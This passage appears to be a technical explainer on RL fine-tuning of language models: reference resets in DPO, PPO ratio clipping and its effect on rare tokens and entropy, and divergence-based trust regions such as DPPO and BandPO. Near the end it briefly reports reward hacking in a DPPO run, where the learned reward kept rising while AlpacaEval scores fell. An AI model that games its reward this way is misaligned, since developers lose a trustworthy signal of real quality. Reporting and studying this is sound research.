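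Rebel-OnPolicy avoids the bias by fitting the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. Its sample bound grows logarithmically with the number of features, while the other bounds grow in proportion to that number. Its loss is the same as a squared-loss version of online DPO, except that it divides by π_t instead of the base policy. An algorithm can therefore draw fresh responses without being an instance of APMD. Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method for preference games, uses the current policy as the reference for each batch, but online IPO keeps the original reference policy.

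### What the proofs assume about the model

Theorem 3.1 applies to any sequence of policies accurate enough to meet its tolerance. The bounds on steps and samples require much more, namely that the features never change during training and that rewards are a weighted sum of those features. The second assumption ensures that the model can represent the exact solution of each round.

Resets do not help in the earlier single-feature example, which violates the assumption about rewards. If the best action starts out too rare, the reward gradient pushes the model's only weight in the wrong direction. The penalty's gradient is zero at the reference, so each round starts by moving the weight the wrong way and ends with the best action less likely than before. Each round continues from where the last one stopped, so enough rounds would drive the best action's probability to zero.

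A language model's features change as it trains, so nobody knows how closely these bounds describe it. Huang and colleagues demonstrate resets only on the small artificial problem described above.

### Moving only the sampling policy

An alternative is to keep the original reference in the loss but sample new responses from the latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study this form of online DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, their algorithm samples pairs of responses from the current policy, collects Bradley–Terry preferences and finds the policy with the lowest DPO loss on the new pairs. The aim is to reach the KL-regularised optimum for the original reference, not the highest possible reward.

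They measure coverage by how much a response's features vary under a policy, because comparisons give little information about the reward in directions where the features vary little. The measure is the largest ratio, in any direction, of the variance under the optimal policy to the variance under the sampling policy. For a softmax-linear policy whose weights are a distance r from the optimum, this ratio is at most exp(2r).

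If the starting distance is 3, the factor could be as large as 403. A first batch large enough to halve the distance lowers this limit to 20, and halving the distance again lowers it to 4.5. Each batch improves the policy that generates the next one, which makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

They prove that the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If S is the batch size needed for the first round, reaching an error of ε takes about S log(1/ε) comparisons in total. In the worst case, a method that samples only from the original policy needs about S/ε². For ε = 0.01, these totals are 4.6 S and 10,000 S, ignoring constants.

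This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' warning that online DPO with a fixed reference may suffer coverage collapse. Kim and colleagues assume that every round finds the exact minimum of its loss, so there is no gradient path along which the policy could collapse. They also assume that the optimal policy's features have at least some minimum variance in every direction, which is a demanding assumption when β is small. For three equally likely reference actions with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and β = 0.1, the minimum variance in a tabular policy is at most 0.000045.

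On practical alignment tasks, Kim and colleagues found that on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily over successive rounds. Some existing methods got worse with more rounds. These results support sampling from the latest policy, but they do not test reference resets.

### Resets in practice

Several teams adopted resets before this theory existed. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath's developers moved the reference when they retrained the reward model, and that DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL used periodic resets. The developers of ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, had found that the KL penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow training. This finding supports the half of the dilemma that says a fixed reference can hold a policy back. It does not show that resets kept good responses from becoming rare, and ProRL also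 used a modified form of clipping. Other successful recipes, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty, so a run can succeed without resets.

In preference optimisation, the idea goes back at least to trust-region DPO, from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). It comes in two forms, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. A hard update replaces the reference with the current model at fixed intervals. A soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way:

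new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and describes applying it at fixed intervals of gradient steps. With α = 0.1, the original model's share of the reference falls below 10% after 22 updates. Nash Prox uses a similar moving average for its second reference.

Trust-region DPO scored higher than DPO with a fixed reference, and lowering β alone did not achieve the same result. With exact optimisation, T hard resets at weight β would lead to the same policy as one run at β/T, so the advantage must come from the path that training takes or from stopping before each loss reaches its minimum.

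The mechanism is less clear than in APMD. The 2024 paper links overoptimisation to training that lowers the probability of responses in the dataset, and reports that moving references reduce overoptimisation. But a hard reset also returns every DPO margin to zero, so the gradient weight of a pair with βm = 2 rises from 0.12 to 0.5. Training then pushes down an already rare dispreferred response about four times as hard, which could make likelihood displacement worse. The method's success suggests that other effects outweighed this one in the cases tested, but the problem could still occur elsewhere. The paper also warns that long intervals between hard updates may not suit small datasets.

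### Losing the anchor to the original model

Resetting the reference policy removes the penalty for the changes made so far. If each round is solved exactly, the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities changes every round by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the reward model misjudges that difference in the same way each round, the error accumulates.

Suppose a reward model swaps the top two scores in the three-response example, giving the best response 0.9 and the runner-up 1. At β = 1 with a fixed reference, the best response's probability ends at 0.047, slightly below its initial 0.050. With resets, it falls to about 0.003 after 30 rounds and 0.0004 after 50. Theorem 3.1 still holds, but its guarantee now applies to the response that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

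Resets also exaggerate the majority's preference when opinions are divided. If 60% of people prefer one response, ten rounds at β = 1, each solved exactly, make the policy almost certain to choose it, just as a fixed reference at β = 0.1 does.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a static reference as stable but possibly less adaptable. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor, updates may continue in a biased direction. In experiments with trust-region DPO, however, policies moved further from the original fine-tuned model than those trained with standard methods, yet suffered less from overoptimisation. Distance from the original model is therefore an imperfect guide to damage, though a policy that moves further depends more on the reward being right.

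Retraining the reward model at each reset, as DeepSeekMath's developers did, gives the trainer a chance to correct errors before they build up. A trainer can also keep a light penalty towards the original model alongside the heavier one towards the latest policy, as Nash Prox does. With weights β₀ and β₁ for the two penalties and exact updates on a fixed reward, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

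π_base(y) × exp(c_t r(y)), where c_t = (1 − (β₁/(β₀ + β₁))^t)/β₀.

Since c_t only rises, the highest-scoring response still never loses probability. But c_t can't exceed 1/β₀, so total drift is limited. With β₀ = 0.1, the limit is the optimum for a fixed reference at β = 0.1. If β₁ = 1, the policy covers 61% of the distance to that optimum in ten rounds, measured in log-ratios. Without the light penalty, it would reach the optimum after ten rounds and keep moving.

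## What does ratio clipping do to rare actions?

Ratio clipping is the usual way to limit how far one round of training moves a policy. Once a sampled action's probability has changed by a set fraction, usually 20%, clipping removes the incentive to change it further. Clipping does little to protect rare actions, because their probabilities can keep falling from round to round and it doesn't limit changes to actions that the policy did not sample. It can also make a rare action that turns out to be good recover more slowly.

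### The clipped objective

Each round of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) starts with the current policy, π_old, generating a batch of responses. The trainer then takes one or more gradient steps on that batch. Each sampled token has a probability ratio r = π/π_old and an advantage A, which estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

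For one sampled token, the objective is

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A),

where clip replaces r with the nearest value between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. With both settings at the usual 0.2, this interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The gradient then affects the token's probability as follows:

| Advantage | r below 0.8 | r between 0.8 and 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises it | Raises it | No effect |
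| Negative | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it |

With a positive advantage, the objective grows with r up to 1.2 and is flat above that. With a negative advantage, it grows as r falls to 0.8 and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if updates on other tokens have pushed a token with a positive advantage down to r = 0.7, the gradient still raises its probability.

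Making the objective flat outside the interval does not keep the ratio inside it. A single large step can move a token's ratio from r = 1 to far outside the interval. If a token has probability 0.01, raising its logit by 1 raises its probability to 0.027, a ratio of 2.7. Once the ratio is outside, the token's own gradient is zero and does not move the ratio back. Updates on other tokens can move it further, because the model's weights are shared.

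*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling. The trained policy still equals π_old then, so every ratio is 1. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, clipping never acts and PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient. The coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved for REINFORCE with exact gradients therefore applies unchanged to that version of PPO.

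Clipping also never applies to actions missing from the batch. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its logit and lowers every other token's. Whether clipping stops this update depends only on the sampled token's ratio.

Suppose again that the policy gives the best action a probability of 0.05, a runner-up 0.90 and a bad action 0.05. A batch of eight samples misses the best action 66% of the time. The runner-up can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because that would require a probability of 1.08. The same is true of any action that starts a round with a probability above 0.83. If one round of training on a batch that missed the best action raised the runner-up to 0.999, the best action would keep at most 0.001, a fiftieth of its starting probability, and clipping would not have affected either action.

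### A limit per round is not a floor

Even if clipping strictly prevented a probability from falling below 0.8 times its value at the start of each round, the probability could still fall to 11% of its original value after 10 rounds and 0.0014% after 50. The limit compounds because π_old is replaced every round, unlike a truncation floor measured against a fixed reference policy.

Limits on single tokens also do little to limit the change in a whole response's probability. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less likely in one round, no token comes near the limit, but the response keeps only 13% of its probability. If every token fell to the limit, the response would keep about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its probability.

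A rare action also recovers slowly under this kind of limit. An action whose probability grows by the full 20% every round needs 47 rounds to rise from 0.0001 to 0.5. With an upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio instead of 1.2, it needs 35 rounds.

### The case for a higher upper limit

The value 1.28 comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for mathematical reasoning built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In early runs with GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the responses sampled for some prompts became nearly identical. The developers attributed part of this to the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. They found that the tokens affected by the upper limit during training had an average probability below 0.2.

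*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that clipping fell mostly on low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run. This is because, under softmax, the same logit increase multiplies a small probability by more than a large one. Raising a logit by 0.3 multiplies a probability of 0.01 by 1.35, which is over the clipping limit, but multiplies a probability of 0.9 by only 1.03.

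DAPO therefore sets ε_high to 0.28. It leaves ε_low at 0.2 because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. Raising ε_high kept entropy higher. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts, rose from 36% to 38% when the change was added to a version that already excluded overlong responses from the loss. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain equals 0.6 of a problem, and the paper reports no repeated runs for the comparison.

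A higher limit helps only after the policy has sampled the rare action. The figures of 47 and 35 rounds assume that the policy samples it in every round, with a positive advantage each time. DAPO samples 16 responses per prompt. If a useful opening token has a probability of 0.0001, it appears in about one of every 625 visits to the prompt, so saving 12 rounds matters little. Updates on similar prompts can also raise the token's probability, but they too depend on sampling it.

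### Why the two limits change entropy in opposite directions

Park and colleagues analyse how each limit changes entropy. Their argument is simplest for natural policy gradient, which changes each action's log probability in proportion to its advantage. Write H for the entropy of the next-token distribution. For a small step, the change in H is roughly proportional to the policy's average of

A(a) × (−log π(a) − H).

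Slightly raising the logit of an action with probability below exp(−H) increases the policy's entropy H, and slightly lowering it reduces H, because −log π(a) for such an action is above its average over the policy, which is H. The effects are reversed for actions with probability above exp(−H).

When the lower clipping limit stops an update that would have made a rare action rarer, entropy ends up higher than it would have without clipping. Entropy ends up lower if the upper limit stops an update that would have made a rare action more common. Both effects hold only if the affected actions have probabilities below exp(−H), where H is the policy's entropy.

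Suppose one token has a probability of 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each. H is 0.28, so exp(−H) is 0.76. The common token's probability is above this value, and the rare tokens' probabilities are far below it. In a uniform distribution, every token's probability equals exp(−H), so the bracket is zero and clipping has no first-order effect on entropy.

Park and colleagues prove the signs under what they call the heavy-head assumption, which requires the most likely token to have a probability of at least 1 − δ₀. The value of δ₀ depends on the clipping limits, the step size and the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it can be at most about 0.013, so the top token needs a probability of roughly 0.987 or more. They found that on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. On Llama3-70B-Instruct,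 the figure ranged from 50% to 70% across five datasets.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the positions where the model has a real choice between tokens, and these positions matter most for exploration. The signs may still hold there, since they only require a clipped token's probability to be below exp(−H).

The proof also covers only a single step on one sampled token. For ordinary policy gradient with the same vocabulary and limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the step size times the advantage must exceed about 8 before any ratio leaves the interval. Below that, the theorem holds only because both clipping terms are zero. The version for natural policy gradient is more informative, since a product of about 0.2 is enough to move a ratio outside the interval. Real training takes many steps on shared weights, so the evidence for this explanation has to come mainly from experiments.

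### Testing each limit separately

In the most direct test, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one step on a batch, when clipping could not yet act. They then made four copies of the model and optimiser state, and gave each the same second step with neither clipping limit, only the lower one, only the upper one, or both. Averaged over 18 such comparisons, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. The ranges cover each limit's effect with the other off and on. These changes come from a single update, and a training run contains hundreds or thousands.

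Another experiment used random rewards, scoring each response 0 or 1 with equal probability. Such rewards contain no information about quality, so on average the unclipped part of the update should not change entropy to first order. With equal upper and lower clipping limits, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, as expected if the upper limit has the stronger effect. In the same experiment on a model with random weights, whose token distribution is nearly uniform, entropy changed by less than 0.0001 over the whole run.

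With real rewards, entropy also tends to fall because training suppresses incorrect responses. Removing the upper limit slowed the fall but did not stop it. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics problems. Mean@32 is the average accuracy of 32 attempts, and Pass@32 is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

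| Clipping | Mean@32 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Without the upper limit, Pass@32 rose by 5.0 points, a little over twice the standard error of that gain. This is the most relevant result here because Pass@32 is a closer measure of response coverage than entropy is. The gain came mostly from AIME 2024, where Pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2, while on the easier MATH500 it fell slightly. Without the lower limit, Pass@32 dropped by about one standard error, which could be noise.

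Park and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of upper and lower limits on the 3B model. Runs with higher entropy had higher Pass@32, but Mean@32 had no clear relationship with entropy. Too tight a lower limit can make entropy grow out of control, which happened at ε_low = 0.1 with all three upper limits they tried, but not at 0.15.

### What happens without clipping

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares five clipping settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Entropy before training was 0.366. The last two columns show averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

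| Setting | Interval | Final entropy | Avg@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| Default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Higher upper limit | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Looser lower limit | 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | None | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

The paper lists the unclipped run among those that suffered entropy collapse, but also reports that it had the second-highest entropy of all the clipping variants. Both are true, because its entropy of 0.067 is almost four times the default run's but less than a fifth of the untrained model's. The paper also states in its summary that raising the lower threshold reduces collapse. This is correct if "threshold" means the limit itself, such as 0.88, but not if it means ε_low, which has to be lowered to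 reduce collapse.

These results fit Park and colleagues' account. Removing both limits raised entropy relative to the default, as expected if the upper limit has the stronger effect. The run that kept the lower limit and relaxed only the upper one ended with eight times the entropy of the unclipped run. The lower limit therefore seems to have done a lot to keep rare tokens available once the upper limit was relaxed.

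However, clipping is not the main cause of the collapse. In a run with one update per batch, where clipping could not act, entropy still fell from 0.366 to 0.118. That run also had the highest Pass@64 of the settings mentioned here, at 74.4, with an average accuracy of 44.1. More updates on the same batch made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under the higher upper limit.

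Higher entropy again did not mean better coverage. The tighter lower limit more than doubled final entropy compared with the default, but Pass@64 was lower. All these figures come from one model and appear to be from single runs, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

### What a higher upper limit leaves unchanged

Most of the fall in entropy comes from common tokens in good responses, which the upper limit hardly affects. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* divides updates into four groups by whether the token is common or rare and whether its advantage is positive or negative. Rewarding common tokens or penalising rare ones reduces entropy, while the other two groups of updates increase it. A higher upper limit strengthens only the updates that reward rare tokens.

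Further experiments in *Revisiting Entropy* support this. Entropy fell to 0.015 when training used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and rose to 0.884 when it used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Neither run matched the default's average accuracy.

In one experiment, deleting the updates of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages left entropy at 0.058, compared with 0.018 for the default. The upper clipping limit also deletes updates with positive advantages, but it lowers entropy because it removes updates on rare tokens. Random deletion mostly removes updates on common tokens, which make up most of any response.

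Raising the upper limit also doesn't hold entropy at a chosen level. In the run with a limit of 1.28, entropy rose well above its value before training. *Revisiting Entropy* proposes adjusting the weight on positive-advantage tokens during training, lowering it when entropy is below a target and raising it when entropy is above. With a target of 0.2, entropy ended at 0.187, average accuracy was 45.7 and Pass@64 was 73.2. This method controls entropy more directly, but it doesn't distinguish a rare token that leads to a better answer from one that happened to appear in a correct response.

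### What the convergence proofs cover

Several proofs show that versions of PPO with clipping converge. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, a 2023 paper by Nai-Chieh Huang and colleagues, builds on a different way of writing the objective. When both limits use the same ε, the objective for one sample equals a constant minus

|A| × max(0, ε − s(r − 1)),

where s is 1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. This is a hinge loss, the kind of loss that support vector machines use, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a large enough margin. Here the margin is ε.

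The paper proves that a variant of the algorithm converges to the optimal policy. In the tabular case, this variant updates the probabilities directly by mirror descent instead of taking gradient steps on logits. For neural networks, it computes improved probabilities and then fits the network to them by regression. In that case, the best policy found in T iterations approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, and the clipping range changes only the constant factor.

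This mirror descent update avoids the problem with rare actions, because the change in an action's logit does not shrink as the action becomes rare. The algorithm still has to keep estimating the advantages of rare actions, and clipping does not ensure that it does. Park and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof that PPO-Clip converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and a 2025 proof of global convergence with an explicit rate. Convergence to a stationary point is weak reassurance for a softmax policy, because the gradient is also close to zero when the best action's probability is close to zero.

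Huang and colleagues separate the effects of clipping and the KL penalty. They add clipping to PPO-NoClip to get PPO-Lite, and prove that it also learns a near-optimal policy, using resources that depend on the base model's response coverage. The strong KL penalty towards the latest reference still provides the protection. Clipping reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient, but does not directly improve the optimisation.

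Clipping can reduce the noise that importance weights add to the gradient estimate. If a response had a probability of 0.001 when the batch was sampled and now has 0.1, its probability ratio is 100, so each copy in the batch counts 100 times. A batch of 1,000 contains one copy on average, but 37% of batches contain none and some contain several, so the gradient estimate varies widely. When the advantage is positive, clipping removes the sample's contribution once its ratio passes the upper limit. This reduces the noise but also ignores a response that was becoming more likely. When the advantage is negative, standard PPO doesn't reduce this noise, because it puts no upper limit on the ratio.

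These results do not support relying on clipping alone. For example, the guarantee for PPO-Lite does not cover DAPO because DAPO has no KL penalty.

### Limits that depend on an action's probability

A fixed ratio gives rare tokens much less room to move than common ones. Dynamic Clipping Policy Optimization (DCPO), a method from 2025, instead sets each token's limits according to its probability under π_old. One rule of this kind requires

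(r − 1) × π ≤ ε,

where π is the token's new probability. If q is its old probability, then π = rq, and solving for r gives

r ≤ ½ + ½√(1 + 4ε/q).

| Old probability | Largest ratio at ε = 0.2 | Largest new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 1 (the ratio cannot exceed 1.11) |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 45 | 0.0045 |

If an action's probability rose by the full amount every round, it would go from 0.0001 to above 0.5 in seven rounds, compared with 47 under the fixed limit of 1.2.

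The same rule would be dangerous for falling probabilities, where it becomes (1 − r) × rq ≤ ε. Since (1 − r) × r is never more than ¼, the condition always holds at ε = 0.2 when q is 0.8 or less, and such a token could fall to zero in one round. A method that loosens the upper limit for rare tokens therefore needs a separate lower limit to protect them.

There is also a reason to limit how much an update can raise a rare token's probability. By the gradient formulas in *Revisiting Entropy*, a sampled token with probability p changes the logits by an amount roughly proportional to r|A|(1 − p). Given the same ratio r and advantage A, a token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has at least seven times the effect of one at 0.9. If a position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer one is sampled a tenth of the time but accounts for 90% of the average squared size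 of the update. A few rare tokens can therefore dominate a batch's update, and many of them will be irrelevant to whether the answer was right.

A higher upper limit makes this worse, because the update is also proportional to r. Under the rule above, a meaningless token with a probability of 0.0001 could become 45 times more likely after appearing in one correct response. The fixed limit of 1.2 prevents most of the growth caused by the token's own updates, but it slows a useful rare token just as much.

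Both problems arise partly because a ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. The ratio is 2 when a probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, but only 1.8 when it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Some newer methods therefore limit a divergence between the old and new policies instead.

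## Do trust regions protect rare actions better than clipping?

Trust regions based on total variation or KL divergence let a useful rare action become common much faster than ratio clipping does, but they do less to stop a rare action from disappearing. An action with probability 0.001 can fall almost to zero while shifting only 0.001 of the total probability, which is far below the limits that trainers use.

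### The improvement guarantee

A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the current policy, π_old, that estimates of how an update will change average reward are reliable. These estimates can be wrong because the batch is sampled from π_old, while the average reward of a new policy π depends on the states π reaches. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far.

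In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford gave an exact formula for the change in reward. It averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the new policy visits. A trainer can't compute this without running the new policy, so practical methods use the old policy's states instead. This gives the surrogate objective

L(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of π(a)/π_old(a) × A(a),

where the average is over states and actions from π_old, and γ is the discount factor.

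Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, keeps the surrogate accurate by moving only part of the way towards a better policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ′.

Each round, every action keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its probability, whether or not the batch contained it. This protects actions more strictly than ratio clipping does, but the permitted losses compound. With α = 0.1, an action is guaranteed to keep 90% of its probability after one round, but only 0.5% after 50.

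John Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to new policies of any form in 2015, in the paper that introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). As Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, the bound is

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π) − 2γA_max D²/(1 − γ)².

Here J is the expected discounted reward, A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The surrogate grows in proportion to a small step, while the penalty grows with the square of the step, so a small enough step in a direction that raises the surrogate must improve the policy.

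The step may have to be tiny. If π′ has an average advantage of 0.1 over the old policy, A_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, α must be below about 0.0005 for the bound to guarantee that the mixture improves on the old policy.

The guarantee also concerns average reward, not the probability of any action. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) defines monotonic improvement as each new policy performing at least as well as the last, and shows how to choose REINFORCE's step size and batch size so that this holds with high probability, including for softmax policies. But monotonic improvement does not protect the best response, because the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved also satisfies it.

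### From the theorem to practical algorithms

TRPO maximises the surrogate objective subject to a limit on divergence. This requires information about the objective's curvature, which takes too much computation to obtain for a large language model. PPO replaced the limit with ratio clipping.

Qi and colleagues derive a version of the bound for language models, which generate a finite number of tokens T and usually have no discounting. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, then

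J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L′(π) − 2R_max T(T − 1)D²,

where L′ is a similar surrogate that uses the reward of the whole response. For responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty at D = 0.2 is about 80,000, although average reward can't change by more than 1. Bringing the penalty below 0.01 would require D to be below 0.00007.

They also give a second bound, which they consider more suitable for long responses. It subtracts 4R_max D_sum from the surrogate, where D_sum is the expected total variation summed over a response's tokens. Because the surrogate is at most 2R_max D_sum, this bound can never guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the new policy can be.

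Practical algorithms also check divergence only at states in the batch, whereas D in the first bound is the maximum over all states. Like clipping, they set some gradients to zero without forcing the policy to stay inside the trust region. Only experiments can therefore justify a particular threshold.

### DPPO

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, keeps PPO's general form but replaces the test on the sampled token's ratio. It removes a token's update if the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's ratio r further from 1. This happens when

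- A > 0, r > 1 and the divergence is above δ, or
- A < 0, r < 1 and the divergence is above δ.

The divergence can be either total variation, with δ usually 0.15 or 0.2, or KL(π_old ‖ π), with δ = 0.05. An update that moves the ratio back towards 1 is always allowed.

The first two rows of the table are examples from Qi and colleagues. The third adds a rare token whose probability falls almost to zero. In the last two columns, all tokens other than the one listed count as a single outcome.

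| Change in probability | Ratio | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 to 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0059 |

PPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would block further change in the first and third cases but not in the second. DPPO with a total variation threshold of 0.15 or a KL threshold of 0.05 would block it only in the second, so it allows the useful rise in the first case but also the fall in the third. A total variation threshold of 0.2 would allow all three changes.

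Computing the full divergence over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version merges all tokens except the sampled one, so its total variation is |π(a) − π_old(a)|. The top-K version keeps the 20 most likely tokens under the old policy, plus the sampled token, and merges the rest. Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence, and the two performed similarly in experiments.

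Both approximations can miss changes among the merged tokens. Suppose the sampled token stays at 0.9 while one alternative falls from 0.05 to zero and another rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The true total variation is 0.05, but the binary version gives zero.

In one run with a learned reward, the average probability outside the 20 most likely tokens fell from 0.6% to about 0.1% over 100 steps. Qi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the top-K approximation stays accurate. It also means that the policy became about six times less likely to sample a token outside the top 20. Many of those tokens were probably bad choices, but the measurement can't distinguish them from good ones.

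### DPPO's experiments

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model was known to be able to solve. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%.

Part of the instability arose because the program that generates responses and the program that computes gradients give slightly different token probabilities, even with identical weights. DPPO was stable when it measured divergence from the probabilities used to generate the responses, but collapsed when it used probabilities that the training program had recomputed.

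Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise an unrestricted method. They found it was enough to block updates with negative advantages on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. The damage in this test therefore came from pushing down common tokens too hard, which is a different problem from the loss of rare ones.

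In a second set of experiments, more relevant to rare actions, Qi and colleagues started from GRPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.28 and removed one or both limits for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. Removing both worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed.

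This supports the concern about falling probabilities, since entropy collapsed when rare tokens had no lower limit. It also suggests that a high enough upper limit can offset the effect, at least on entropy, though the experiment used only one 1.7B model.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and reached higher average accuracy on competition mathematics. GRPO's entropy became excessively high in all five, so DPPO's advantage here did not come from keeping more randomness in the policy.

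DPPO also did well with a learned reward, the setting closest to preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to open-ended requests, a 4B model's length-adjusted win rate after 150 training steps was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO, up from 59.4% before training. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later versions of the model scored lower on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Like a reset reference, a trust region around the latest policy doesn't limit how far the policy can follow a reward model's mistakes over many rounds.

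### BandPO turns a divergence limit into clipping limits

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of fixed ratio limits. For each sampled token, it finds the highest and lowest probabilities the token could have in any policy within a chosen divergence of the old one. It then divides these by the token's old probability to get the clipping limits.

This looks like an optimisation over the whole vocabulary, but the solution is simple. The cheapest way to change one token's probability is to scale all the others by the same factor, which leaves only one unknown. If p is the token's old probability, the limits for total variation are

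1 − δ/p and 1 + δ/p,

with the lower limit replaced by zero if it is negative and the upper one by 1/p if the new probability would exceed 1. For KL divergence there is no closed formula, so a program finds the limits numerically.

Because the probabilities of all other tokens scale by the same factor, the divergence in this calculation equals DPPO's binary divergence. The two methods therefore block the same updates when they use the same threshold and KL direction. Both papers use a KL threshold of 0.05 in their main experiments.

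The table shows how far a token's own updates can move its probability in one round before each rule switches them off:

| Old probability | Ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.28 | Total variation limit of 0.15 | KL limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.031 to 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.000025 to 0.078 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.00128 | 0 to 0.151 | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ to 0.054 |

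If a useful action starts at a probability of 0.001 and rises as much as allowed each round, it passes 0.5 after four rounds under the total variation limit and after 26 under the ratio limit of 1.28. But the total variation limit also allows any action with a probability of 0.15 or less to fall to zero in a single round. The KL lower limit is always above zero, because this direction of KL becomes infinite when an action is removed, but for very rare actions it is too low to matter. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, as an action's probability p approaches zero, the upper limit on the probability ratio grows without bound and the lower limit approaches zero.

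A token's probability is unlikely to fall that far in one round of real training. The gradient on a sampled token is scaled by its probability ratio, so the push against it weakens as its probability falls. But smaller drops, each well within the limit, can accumulate over many rounds.

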